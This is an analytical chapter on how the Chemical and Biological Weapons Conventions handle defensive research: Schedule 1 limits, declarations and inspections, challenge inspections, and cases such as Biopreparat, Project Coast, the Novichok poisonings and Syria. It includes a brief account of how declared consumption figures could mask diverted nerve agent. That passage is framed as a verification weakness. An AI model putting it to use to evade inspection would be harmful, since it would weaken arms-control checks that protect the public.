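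The general purpose criterion already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, so the additions to Schedule 1 mattered more for defence laboratories. Before June 2020, a state could make Novichoks for protective purposes at any number of sites, with no numerical limit on the amount. Afterwards, the added chemicals counted towards the one-tonne limit, and only the small-scale facility and the one other protective site could make them for defence.

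The treaty has no specific rules for sites that are already working with a chemical when members add it to the list. The OPCW addressed this in its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). States normally give 180 days' notice before changing a declared site, but the OPCW let work at declared sites continue while governments updated their declarations by 2 October 2020. By the same date, governments had to declare any undeclared sites that were already making the newly listed chemicals and were due to continue in 2021. The guidance did not relax the limit on the number of protective sites, so a state that had been making Novichoks for defence at a third site would have had to stop or move the work.

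Members made both changes in annexes, which are easier to alter than the main articles. The 2019 additions took effect for every member 180 days after the OPCW's Director-General announced their approval. The permitted purposes are in Article II, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that putting definitions there prevents members from changing them through the procedure for technical and administrative changes. Members can therefore list a new nerve agent fairly quickly, but they cannot easily rewrite a permitted purpose that proves too broad.

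### The law-enforcement exemption

Article II(9)(d) permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", as quoted in *Fundamental Provisions* from India's National Authority CWC. The treaty does not define law enforcement or limit the tonnage or number of sites. Members must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but not how much of each. The type and quantity must still be consistent with the purpose, which, in the American commentary's example, rules out using nerve agent to catch escaped prisoners.

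Protective work on unlisted chemicals has no numerical limits either, but it must be "directly related" to protection. The law-enforcement exemption has no such restriction. It covers "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", which implies that law enforcement is broader than riot control. A government could therefore argue that police may use chemicals much stronger than tear gas, such as sedatives that act on the brain.

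Russia used chemicals of this kind in 2002 to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. According to LatestLY, the US State Department later said that 129 hostages died. The department added that the United States had long worried that some countries were using the exemption to hide offensive work. The worry is reasonable, because a method for incapacitating everyone in a theatre could also work on soldiers in a bunker.

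Australia, Switzerland and the United States proposed a narrower reading. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted it in March 2021 as the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), and the conference of all members did the same on 1 December, by 85 votes to 10. The decision forbids the police to use such chemicals as aerosols, according to a Swiss government press release, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021).

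Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision was contrary to the convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He estimated that there were about 10,000 such substances, used in agriculture, medicine and other fields. The number is less of a problem than he suggested, because the decision concerns aerosols in law enforcement and does not affect medical uses such as anaesthesia. But he had a point about the missing list, since a police force deciding what to buy cannot look up whether a chemical is covered.

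The State Department exaggerated when it described the vote as effectively ending the exemption, because police may still use tear gas and the decision covers only aerosols. The decision's legal force is open to dispute. It interprets Article II without amending it, and the 85 states that voted for it are fewer than half of the OPCW's members. Because Russia and nine others voted against it, it may not count as an agreement between the parties of the kind that the Vienna Convention takes into account.

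## How protective work is declared and inspected

The CWC's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals would mean little without outside checks. A state that makes these chemicals for protective purposes must describe the site to the OPCW before it opens, submit each year's plans in advance, and report afterwards on what it made and used. Inspectors then compare these declarations with what they find at the site. BWC members have also agreed to report on their defence programmes, but nobody visits their laboratories to check the reports.

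### A year at a protective site

Part VI of the treaty's verification annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the deadlines that would apply if a state with a small-scale facility opened its one other protective site on 1 July 2025 and planned to replace some of the equipment exactly a year later.

| Last date | What the state must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Declare the site's name, location and technical details | 180 days before operations begin |
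| 30 June 2025 | Conclude a facility agreement with the OPCW | Before operations begin |
| 2 October 2025 | Forecast production for 2026 | 90 days before the year begins |
| 2 January 2026 | Announce the new equipment | 180 days before a change |
| 31 March 2026 | Report on activities in 2025 | 90 days after the year ends |

The facility agreement follows a standard model and covers inspection procedures in detail, so inspectors and their hosts don't have to negotiate them when an inspection begins. A state that already has such a site when it joins the treaty gets 30 days to declare it and 180 days to conclude the agreement.

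In the forecast, the state names each chemical it expects to make, with the quantity and purpose. For a site outside the small-scale facility, it must also give the periods when it expects production, which helps the OPCW time a visit.

The report on the past year is much more detailed. For each chemical, the state gives the amount it produced, the listed ingredients it used, the amount it consumed and why, and the amount in store at year's end. It also gives the largest amount in store at any time, because the year-end figure would not show a large stock that was built up in June and gone by December. For each shipment to another site in the country, the state names the recipient and the purpose.

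A separate protective site must also report its production methods, unlike a medical or research site. (The small-scale facility reports its methods whatever the purpose.) The treaty doesn't explain the difference, but a change of method could be an early sign that a defence laboratory was learning to make agent in bulk.

These rules slow research down. A defence laboratory that decides in March to change its declared equipment has to wait until September. That is probably tolerable for testing masks, because the threats change slowly and the laboratory can still vary its experiments with the equipment it has.

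Britain usually files its forecasts early. It sent its forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, six weeks before the deadline, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that had filed such forecasts by the end of March 2026. Finland, Serbia and Belgium missed the deadline but filed before 2026 began.

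Germany and Russia are not among the 24 states on the public list. A state with no declarable production has no forecast to file, so its absence is not evidence of wrongdoing, though a state hiding production would also be absent. The list contains only names and dates. Governments send confidential declarations through a secure electronic system or have an official deliver them, under rules in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013).

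### The "needs" test

Inspectors have a different task at each kind of site. At the small-scale facility, paragraph 21 of Part VI tells them to verify that the state has correctly declared the quantities it produced and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. At the other declared sites, paragraph 28 gives them three things to verify:

- The site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals except the declared ones.
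- The quantities produced, processed or consumed are correctly declared and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".
- Nobody diverts the chemicals or uses them for something else.

Inspectors check a declaration partly by bookkeeping. If a site starts the year with 2 kg of an agent, makes 6 kg, uses 4 kg in filter tests and ships 1 kg to another laboratory, it should have 3 kg left. If they find only 2.5 kg, somebody has to account for the other half kilogram.

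The weak point in this arithmetic is consumption, because inspectors cannot weigh agent that no longer exists. A site that had diverted half a kilogram could report that its tests used 4.5 kg, and the totals would agree. Inspectors can, however, ask how many filters the laboratory tested and how much agent each test needed. If it ran 100 tests at 20 g each, they would account for only 2 kg, and a claim to have used 4.5 kg would look wrong.

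Oddly, paragraph 21 contains no such test, although the small-scale facility may make a hundred times as much as a separate protective site. A state that made 900 kg of nerve agent there for mask tests needing 5 kg would still break Part VI's general rule on justified quantities. But if it declared the 900 kg truthfully, inspectors would satisfy paragraph 21 by confirming the figure. The drafters may have thought that the limits on vessel size, which inspectors check on their first visit, made a needs test less necessary, but it would still have been sensible to include one.

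The test has limits even where it applies. Part VI gives no formula for calculating needs, so inspectors have to understand the research well enough to judge it. But a defence laboratory may not want to explain which agents its filters cannot stop. It is also easier for inspectors to confirm that 400 tests took place than to show that 40 would have been enough. A government that wanted a larger stock could therefore design a larger test programme, and inspectors would have to argue with its scientists about experimental design.

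International shipments are easier to check because the sender and the recipient both report them. The OPCW (2025) counted 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023. Both governments had declared 28 of them, and only the recipient had declared the other. Records match far less often for the less dangerous chemicals on the treaty's other two schedules, where 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold showed discrepancies between the two countries' figures. Most of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but they could make a real diversion harder to notice.

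### How often inspectors come

According to the OPCW, 24 states had a total of 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. The total includes medical and research sites, so the number doing protective work is smaller. Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 that year, or 39 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of the ordinary chemical plants open to inspection. The Schedule 1 visits were also more thorough, averaging 21 inspector days each, compared with about eight at an ordinary plant.

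British records indicate how often a single site is inspected. OPCW inspectors visited Porton Down's small-scale facility in 2025, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that they found no unresolved issues at any of the five British sites they inspected that year. The department's figures show one Schedule 1 inspection in every odd-numbered year since 2013 and none in the even-numbered years. A laboratory that could count on a year without inspectors would have time to do undeclared work and clean up afterwards, though the pattern may be a coincidence of scheduling, and Part VI also provides for monitoring with instruments installed at the site.

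Britain also regulates laboratories that the OPCW does not. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to handle Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and two of them could also produce the chemicals. Only one British organisation filed a Schedule 1 declaration that year, so the two licensed producers were probably making less than 100 g a year, the level at which research sites must be declared. They report to the British government, so licensing helps guard against misuse by a rogue chemist but not by the government.

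Money and staff limit the number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 a year at industrial and Schedule 1 sites before the pandemic, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. According to the OPCW (2025), its members have approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although 32 member states were behind on their contributions at the time.

The 200 inspections in 2024 found many incomplete declarations but little that looked suspicious. In 108 of them, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors took samples for analysis in only six. The published figures do not separate Schedule 1 sites from the rest, so they do not show how well protective laboratories keep their records.

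Routine inspections also cover only the sites that a state declares. Syria had to amend its original declaration 20 times after OPCW experts questioned it. The additions included a production facility and four research and development sites. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the experts had raised were still open. The experts found the omissions through years of interviews, document checks and sampling, and the OPCW could not do the same for every member.

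### Reports on whole defence programmes

Much protective work, such as designing masks, training medics and buying detectors, does not involve producing nerve agents or other Schedule 1 chemicals. Article X(4) of the CWC covers this work by requiring every member to report to the OPCW each year on its protective programme. Inspectors do not verify these reports, so they resemble the BWC's confidence-building measures more than the CWC's declarations about production sites.

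Members take this duty less seriously. By the end of 2025, 165 of the 193 members had reported at least once, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Only 69 reported during 2025, of which 17 said they had no protective programme or measures and 52 described some protective work.

Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Serbia, Singapore and South Korea all filed forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities for 2026, but none of them is on the list of states that reported on a protective programme in 2025. Some may have been planning only medical or research production. Even so, the OPCW had current plans for these countries' facilities but no current account of the defence programmes that any protective production would serve, which makes it harder to judge what the facilities need.

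### The BWC's annual forms

BWC members agreed on confidence-building measures at their 1986 review conference, hoping that regular exchanges of information would reduce suspicion. At first they reported mainly on high-containment laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 they added forms on biological defence programmes, past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories. The reports are due by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year. Members regard the reports as a political commitment, since the treaty does not require them.

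On the biological defence form, a state first declares whether it has a defence research programme. If it has one, it describes the programme's aims, main lines of research, funding and use of contractors. It then describes each main facility, including the location, the laboratory floor area at each containment level, the number of staff, the policy on publishing results and the kinds of microbes or toxins that the staff study.

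If a government answered honestly, others could notice changes that give them reason to ask questions, such as a sudden doubling of high-containment space or a laboratory that stopped publishing. But the form does not cover how much of each agent the laboratory holds, how much it used, or what it plans to make next year, so readers cannot tell whether a stock is larger than its purpose justifies. Quantities would be most useful for toxins, because toxins do not multiply. Under the CWC, states already report quantities of ricin and saxitoxin at declared production sites.

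For most of the measures' history, fewer than half of the BWC's members reported in any given year, though participation rose to around half in the early 2020s. Only a minority of members make their reports public, and the rest restrict them to other governments, so independent researchers cannot compare what many states declare with what their scientists publish.

Iris Hunger, an arms control researcher who reviewed the reports for 1987 to 2003, found many of them incomplete. The BWC's support unit in Geneva collects and circulates the forms but has no authority to assess them, and a state that leaves a section blank faces no penalty. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while concealing a huge biological weapons programme.

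The forms are still useful, mainly because they create a record. A government that leaves a defence laboratory off its form has a harder time explaining the laboratory if someone discovers it later. But the forms don't reveal such omissions, which usually come to light through a defector, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service.

### Challenge inspections

A CWC member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote against it. A defence laboratory may protect secrets unrelated to the accusation, for example by covering equipment, but it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

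No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The OPCW still runs exercises so that its inspectors are ready for one.

Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building. The host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site, which is long enough to remove a small quantity of agent. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. It may also demand an inspection in return.

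Members have used milder procedures instead. In October 2021, 45 of them put formal questions to Russia about the 2020 nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia had ten days to reply and responded with questions of its own, and the exchange settled nothing. States can also invite the OPCW onto their own territory. In 2024, Ukraine requested a visit and gave the OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples that Ukraine had collected near the front line. Two laboratories found tear gas in them. Such an invitation lets the OPCW examine evidence on the victim's territory, but not the laboratory or depot that the chemical came from.

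The possibility of a challenge inspection at short notice may discourage some cheating, although nobody can measure how much. But no state has requested one in almost three decades, including throughout the Syrian case, so a government planning to cheat would probably not worry about it much.

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The BWC has no equivalent of a challenge inspection. In 2022 Russia tried both remedies the treaty offers, consultations under Article V and a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. No other member has used Article VI.

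After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia cited the US Defense Department's funding of the laboratories as evidence of a military purpose. The United States replied that the money came from a programme to reduce biological threats, under a 2005 agreement with Ukraine's health ministry. It said the programme helped Ukraine store dangerous pathogens safely and detect outbreaks, and had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. Ukraine denied having a biological weapons programme and said its laboratories did ordinary public health and veterinary work.

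Defence ministries also pay for legitimate disease surveillance, so the source of the money proves little. Russia did not produce convincing evidence that the laboratories were developing weapons, but no international body could resolve the accusation by inspecting them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any such programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating biological weapons covers alleged use, but Russia's main accusation concerned development.

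BWC members held a formal consultative meeting in Geneva in August and September 2022. Russia asked its questions, the United States and Ukraine answered them, and the meeting ended without agreement on whether the answers were adequate. In October, Russia took its complaint to the Security Council and proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate it.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. Many governments doubted the accusation, and a commission of Council diplomats that included both Russia and the United States would have been a poor way to investigate it.

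The BWC's default is therefore the reverse of the CWC's. A CWC challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it, while a BWC investigation needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member. The BWC's rule makes it practically impossible to investigate a permanent member or its close allies. The CWC's rule would have made it easier for Russia to force an inspection with a weak accusation, but Ukraine would probably have gained from that, since independent inspectors could have reported what the laboratories were doing.

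### The search for a BWC inspectorate

BWC members came closest to creating their own inspectors in 2001. After several years of negotiation, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat chairing the talks, produced a complete draft protocol. It would have made declarations compulsory, including those of biological defence programmes, and set up an organisation comparable to the OPCW. The organisation's staff would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

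The United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would endanger trade secrets and expose sensitive defence research, yet would be unlikely to catch violators. In December the US proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration.

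The American objection had some merit. Equipment for growing a vaccine strain can also grow a weapon, so an inspector who finds it learns little about how the staff will use it later. A defence laboratory also has real secrets, such as which pathogens its country's vaccines do not cover. But OPCW inspectors face similar problems at chemical defence laboratories, and their visits still force governments to keep consistent records and explain them to outsiders. Random visits under the protocol would have done the same for biodefence, even if they had rarely found a violation.

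The agenda of the working group that members set up in 2022 includes verification, confidence-building measures, scientific advice and aid for poorer members. Members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024 they nearly agreed to create two bodies, one to promote cooperation and assistance and the other to review developments in science. Neither would have carried out inspections. The group had not agreed on recommendations by the start of 2026, and late in the year the BWC still has no verification system.

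The American position has shifted somewhat. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI system for verification. Such a system might help spot inconsistencies between a state's reports, its scientists' publications and its equipment purchases. It would still need reliable information from inside defence laboratories, and the BWC does not oblige any member to provide that information.

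## Weapons programmes run under a defensive label

A government that wants forbidden weapons can misuse a protective exemption by declaring a laboratory defensive and then doing weapons work in it. It can also conceal the laboratory and declare nothing, and then it hardly needs an exemption. Stricter conditions on declared work can stop some misuse but do little about concealment. The Soviet Union, South Africa and Syria all ran weapons programmes while belonging to one of the conventions, and Western governments accuse Russia of still running one.

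### The Soviet drug company

The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC and was expanding its own biological weapons programme when it signed. The programme dated from the 1920s and became by far the largest that any country has run, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists.)

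Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, which the government founded in 1973 and presented as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The network employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes some forty research and production sites, whose staff were split about evenly between new weapons and cures, which made the civilian cover convincing. Some of the factories made ordinary microbial products and would have switched to weapons agents only in a war. These factories didn't need to hold any forbidden stock in peacetime, so comparing their stocks with their stated purpose might have revealed nothing.

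The Soviet Union also did real defensive research. A biodefence programme code-named Problem 5 began around the end of the Second World War, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* credits post-war Soviet scientists with aerosol vaccines for mass immunisation. A 1928 report had already recommended that separate organisations handle attack and defence, but it is uncertain how well the two stayed apart. NTI's *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program* (2011) lists Problem 5 but describes its reach into offensive work as unclear. The well-documented weapons work took place in Biopreparat and military institutes, and the Soviet government did not declare it, even as defence.

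The first public sign of the Soviet programme was an accident in 1979, when a filter failed at a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and anthrax spores escaped. Between 60 and 100 people died, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. An émigré newspaper in West Germany printed a vague report that October, and the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. At the BWC's 1986 review conference, the Americans openly accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme, according to Rissanen.

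No inspector got into the city as a result. Some American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the question stayed open until 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then worked out where the victims had been at the time and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

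### Defectors and visits

Western intelligence agencies had collected a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s, but their governments acted only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist from Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the information, and he invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat.

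The visitors saw four institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt and the test chambers were for agriculture. These were civilian excuses, but the BWC would also have let the hosts argue that they were studying plague to protect people from it. A second defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors.

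Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to offensive research that April. His subordinates did not obey, according to a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. In a September joint statement with Britain and the United States, which FAS reproduces, Russia said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent. It also said it had dissolved the defence ministry department responsible for the offensive programme and created a new one for radiological, biological and chemical defence. A government would make the same change whether it was honestly converting its programme or only wanted to rename it.

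The statement led to mutual visits, the closest the Soviet and Russian programme ever came to being inspected. British and American officials visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russian officials visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. At three of the Russian sites, the visitors saw signs of weapons work done since 1975, including hardened production buildings and space for filling weapons.

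But Russia had opened only its non-military sites, and the talks about visiting military laboratories made no progress. Russia also insisted on reciprocity, which let it make counter-accusations. It justified its visit to a British company by claiming that the company made anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, so Russia was using protective work as grounds for an accusation. In the United States, the drug company Pfizer objected so strongly to Russian visits that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. The industry's anger contributed to the United States' decision to reject the BWC's verification protocol in 2001. By then the process had ended, its last step being a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 that Washington did not answer.

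The US government still accuses Russia of breaking the BWC. In 2021 the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme (NDU Press, 2023). The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) adds that Russia is modernising Soviet-era sites that could support one. The Washington Times (2025) quotes that passage and mentions the renovation of a defence ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, north of Moscow. The State Department report also accuses North Korea of having a national offensive programme.

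These are one government's allegations. Russia maintains in a statement in Embassy Life that it "consistently implements" the convention. The institute at Sergiyev Posad also helped test Russia's Covid-19 vaccine, so new laboratories there are compatible with either account.

### Project Coast

South Africa's apartheid government approved Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, in 1981, six years after ratifying the BWC. It ran the work through front companies, chiefly Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology and Delta G Scientific for chemistry. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) explains that the fronts let scientists mix with foreign colleagues and buy materials that a military unit could not.

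The South African military justified Project Coast, its chemical and biological weapons programme, as defensive from the start. During the war in Angola, South African troops captured Cuban vehicles fitted with air filters and carrying gas masks and nerve agent antidotes. General Daniel Knobel, the project's manager, later testified that the army took this as a sign that the Cubans intended to use gas. An army that feared a gas attack would have carried the same equipment. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) found no reliable evidence that South African troops ever faced chemical weapons in Angola.

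The project's papers also contradict the defensive account. Wouter Basson, the army doctor who ran it, listed offensive chemical and biological research among its aims. Troops began defensive training only in 1988, and the project's management committee did not control the companies that made protective clothing. Roodeplaat's scientists looked for poisons that a post-mortem would not detect, and a sales list in Basson's papers included cigarettes contaminated with anthrax.

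*Opening Spaces through Exhibiting Absences*, by Rappert, Smith and Gould, recounts Basson's defensive explanations for such items. He said the poisoned chocolates were meant to show the security forces what agents of the African National Congress (ANC) might do with simple chemicals, the cigarettes to test whether anthrax could harm people that way, and the cholera to test inoculation. A real defensive laboratory might do any of these things, so each explanation is hard to refute on its own. But a laboratory that made poisoned cigarettes only to warn its own side would have no reason to supply them to police and military operatives.

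The chemical work had a similar problem. Project Coast made 20 tons of CR, a strong tear gas, and gave crowd control as the purpose. A subsidiary of the state arms company loaded CR into 1,373 artillery shells for a gun with a range of up to 40 kilometres, which is of little use for crowd control. Knobel said the army would have considered using CR to retaliate after a chemical attack. The CWC, which forbids such retaliation, had not yet taken effect.

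Neither convention's procedures exposed the project. The army dismissed Basson in 1993 after an internal inquiry into covert operations. In 1997 the police arrested him in an Ecstasy sting, which led investigators to trunks full of project documents at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, made many of the documents public the following year. A court acquitted Basson of all criminal charges in 2002.

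The American and British governments had known about the project earlier. On 11 April 1994 their ambassadors told President F. W. de Klerk that they feared Libya might acquire its secrets. They also objected to South Africa's confidence-building declaration under the BWC because they thought it played down the offensive work. After further complaints, South Africa filed a declaration that described a purely defensive programme lasting from 1987 to 1992 and did not mention Roodeplaat. It kept to that account even after the public hearings.

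In *Biological Weapons Convention*, Rappert and Gould (2014) found that South Africa still had not declared an offensive programme and that this omission had received little, if any, attention in BWC meetings. The people they interviewed estimated that fewer than one in ten BWC officials knew about Project Coast. One official told them that it "wasn't actually an offensive programme" because its aim was to find assassination weapons. That is a poor reading of Article I, which covers weapons meant for use against domestic opponents as well as foreign armies.

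*Verification and Transparency*, a later study by Rappert, Tandwa and Gould, argues that other states came to trust South Africa without a full account of its past. The change of government in 1994 and the country's constructive role in BWC meetings probably did more for its reputation than the declarations it submitted. This is reassuring about South Africa, but it also means that a false declaration did it very little harm.

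### Russia and the Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, made the work public in the early 1990s, and the Russian authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the CWC, but no Novichoks. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared.

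Less than six months later, in March 2018, a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity. Their task did not include establishing who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the attack.

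Russia denied involvement and denied ever having had a Novichok programme. It proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the OPCW's Executive Council voted the proposal down. Russian officials also pointed to defensive research on such agents in several other countries, including the Czech Republic, to suggest that the poison might have come from one of them.

In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight in Siberia. A German military laboratory identified a nerve agent of the Novichok group, and the OPCW's tests confirmed a chemical of that type. The chemical resembled the Novichoks that members had just added to Schedule 1 but was not on the list, so only the general purpose criterion covered it. Russia again denied responsibility.

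In October 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners reported that Russia had spread its nerve agent research across several institutes, and that military scientists had disguised some of it as work on antidotes. If that is correct, it is the best recent example of protective research used as cover for weapons work. But the evidence is largely phone records and scientific publications, and no international inspector has checked it.

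Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, European governments reported that the cause was epibatidine, a poison found naturally in certain South American frogs (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States had no reason to dispute the finding, according to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD, 2026). So far only governments, not the OPCW, have made this assessment. Epibatidine is not on the CWC's schedules, and pharmacologists have studied it as a possible painkiller, so a laboratory that held a little of it could easily give a medical reason for having it.

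FDD complains that Russia has faced no meaningful penalty through the OPCW, which is nearly right, though members refused to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council in 2023. FDD goes too far in saying that the OPCW has found a continuing Russian chemical weapons programme. The OPCW has identified poisons in victims and tear gas in samples from Ukraine, but it has not inspected a Russian weapons laboratory or formally attributed these cases to Russia.

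### Syria's research centre

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. OPCW experts soon questioned what it had left out, especially at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the state institute that Western governments consider the core of the weapons programme.

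Samples from one of the centre's sites contained traces of nerve agent ingredients that Syria had not declared there. Syrian officials changed their explanations as the evidence changed, and in 2016 the OPCW's Director-General reported that many of their answers were not scientifically or technically plausible. Syria also insisted that it had never used one of its declared production plants, but the experts concluded from evidence collected since 2014 that staff there had made nerve agent or loaded it into weapons.

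OPCW inspectors visited the centre's laboratories at Barzah and Jamraya twice in 2017 and saw nothing inconsistent with the CWC. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah, and an employee told reporters that the staff had been working on cancer drugs and antidotes to snake venom. This excuse, like Biopreparat's, was mainly medical. On a visit later that year, inspectors found traces of a CWC-controlled chemical at Barzah, and Syria could not explain them to the inspectors' satisfaction.

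Inspectors got much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. The organisation estimated that more than 100 sites that Assad had not declared might have been involved in the programme. By that autumn, its teams had visited 19 sites, 15 of them undeclared, interviewed former weapons staff and collected thousands of documents. Some of the suspected sites may turn out to be unrelated to the programme, and the work is slow. In September 2026, a notice in *Pandora Report 9.04.2026* (Shaw, 2026) still described Syria's efforts to deal with this legacy as ongoing.

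### What stricter conditions could have stopped

Most of these cases involved concealment. The Soviet Union hid its weapons institutes, Russia left Novichoks out of its declaration, and Syria left out laboratories and a production site. A stricter limit on protective stocks would not have directly affected any of these cases, because a state that hides a laboratory does not report its stocks. A company that trained a forbidden AI model in a secret data centre would likewise have no use for an alignment exemption.

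Project Coast is a mixed case. Its managers said throughout that it was defensive, but South Africa gave other BWC members that explanation only when the programme was already winding down, and it never declared Roodeplaat, the laboratory that made the biological agents. A duty to justify each stock might have embarrassed Basson, who would have had to explain why inoculation tests required enough cholera to start an epidemic. But the duty would have worked only if inspectors had known about the laboratory.

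The cover stories were also less about protection than the phrase "defensive label" suggests. Biopreparat claimed to be a drug company, Roodeplaat looked like a private business, and the cover story for Syria's centre involved cancer. These covers would have been available even without the word "protective" in the BWC, because the treaty would still have had to permit medicine and industry.

The known cases may, however, be a misleading guide to how common misuse is. Hidden sites are discovered when someone reveals that they exist. Misuse inside a declared defence laboratory is harder to recognise, because dangerous agents and secrecy are expected there. The allegation about Russian antidote research would fit this pattern, and there may be other cases that nobody has noticed. The record therefore shows that concealment has been a major problem, but not that misuse is rare.

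Strict conditions can still help against concealment, because they make a hidden site easier to condemn once it is found. Under the CWC, a laboratory that makes nerve agent at an undeclared site is breaking the rules even if the work really is protective, so an accuser has to show only that the production took place. The BWC does not oblige states to declare their laboratories, so the same discovery would lead to a dispute about intentions, like those over the salt mills in Leningrad and the cigarettes in Pretoria.

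Someone still has to find the weapons site. Pasechnik and Mirzayanov revealed Soviet secrets at considerable personal risk, a drugs arrest led to the exposure of Project Coast, and inspectors got proper access in Syria only after the government fell. Better protection for whistleblowers and a right of access to undeclared sites, if states were willing to use it, would probably have exposed more of this work than a narrower definition of defence.

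## Defensive research that makes the threat in order to study it

Defence laboratories sometimes copy a weapon, or alter a germ to make it more dangerous, to learn what their side's defences must withstand. Specialists call this threat characterization. The people doing it may be honest about their purpose, unlike the managers of Biopreparat or Project Coast, but they still produce objects and knowledge that a weapons programme could use.

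### Why defenders want it

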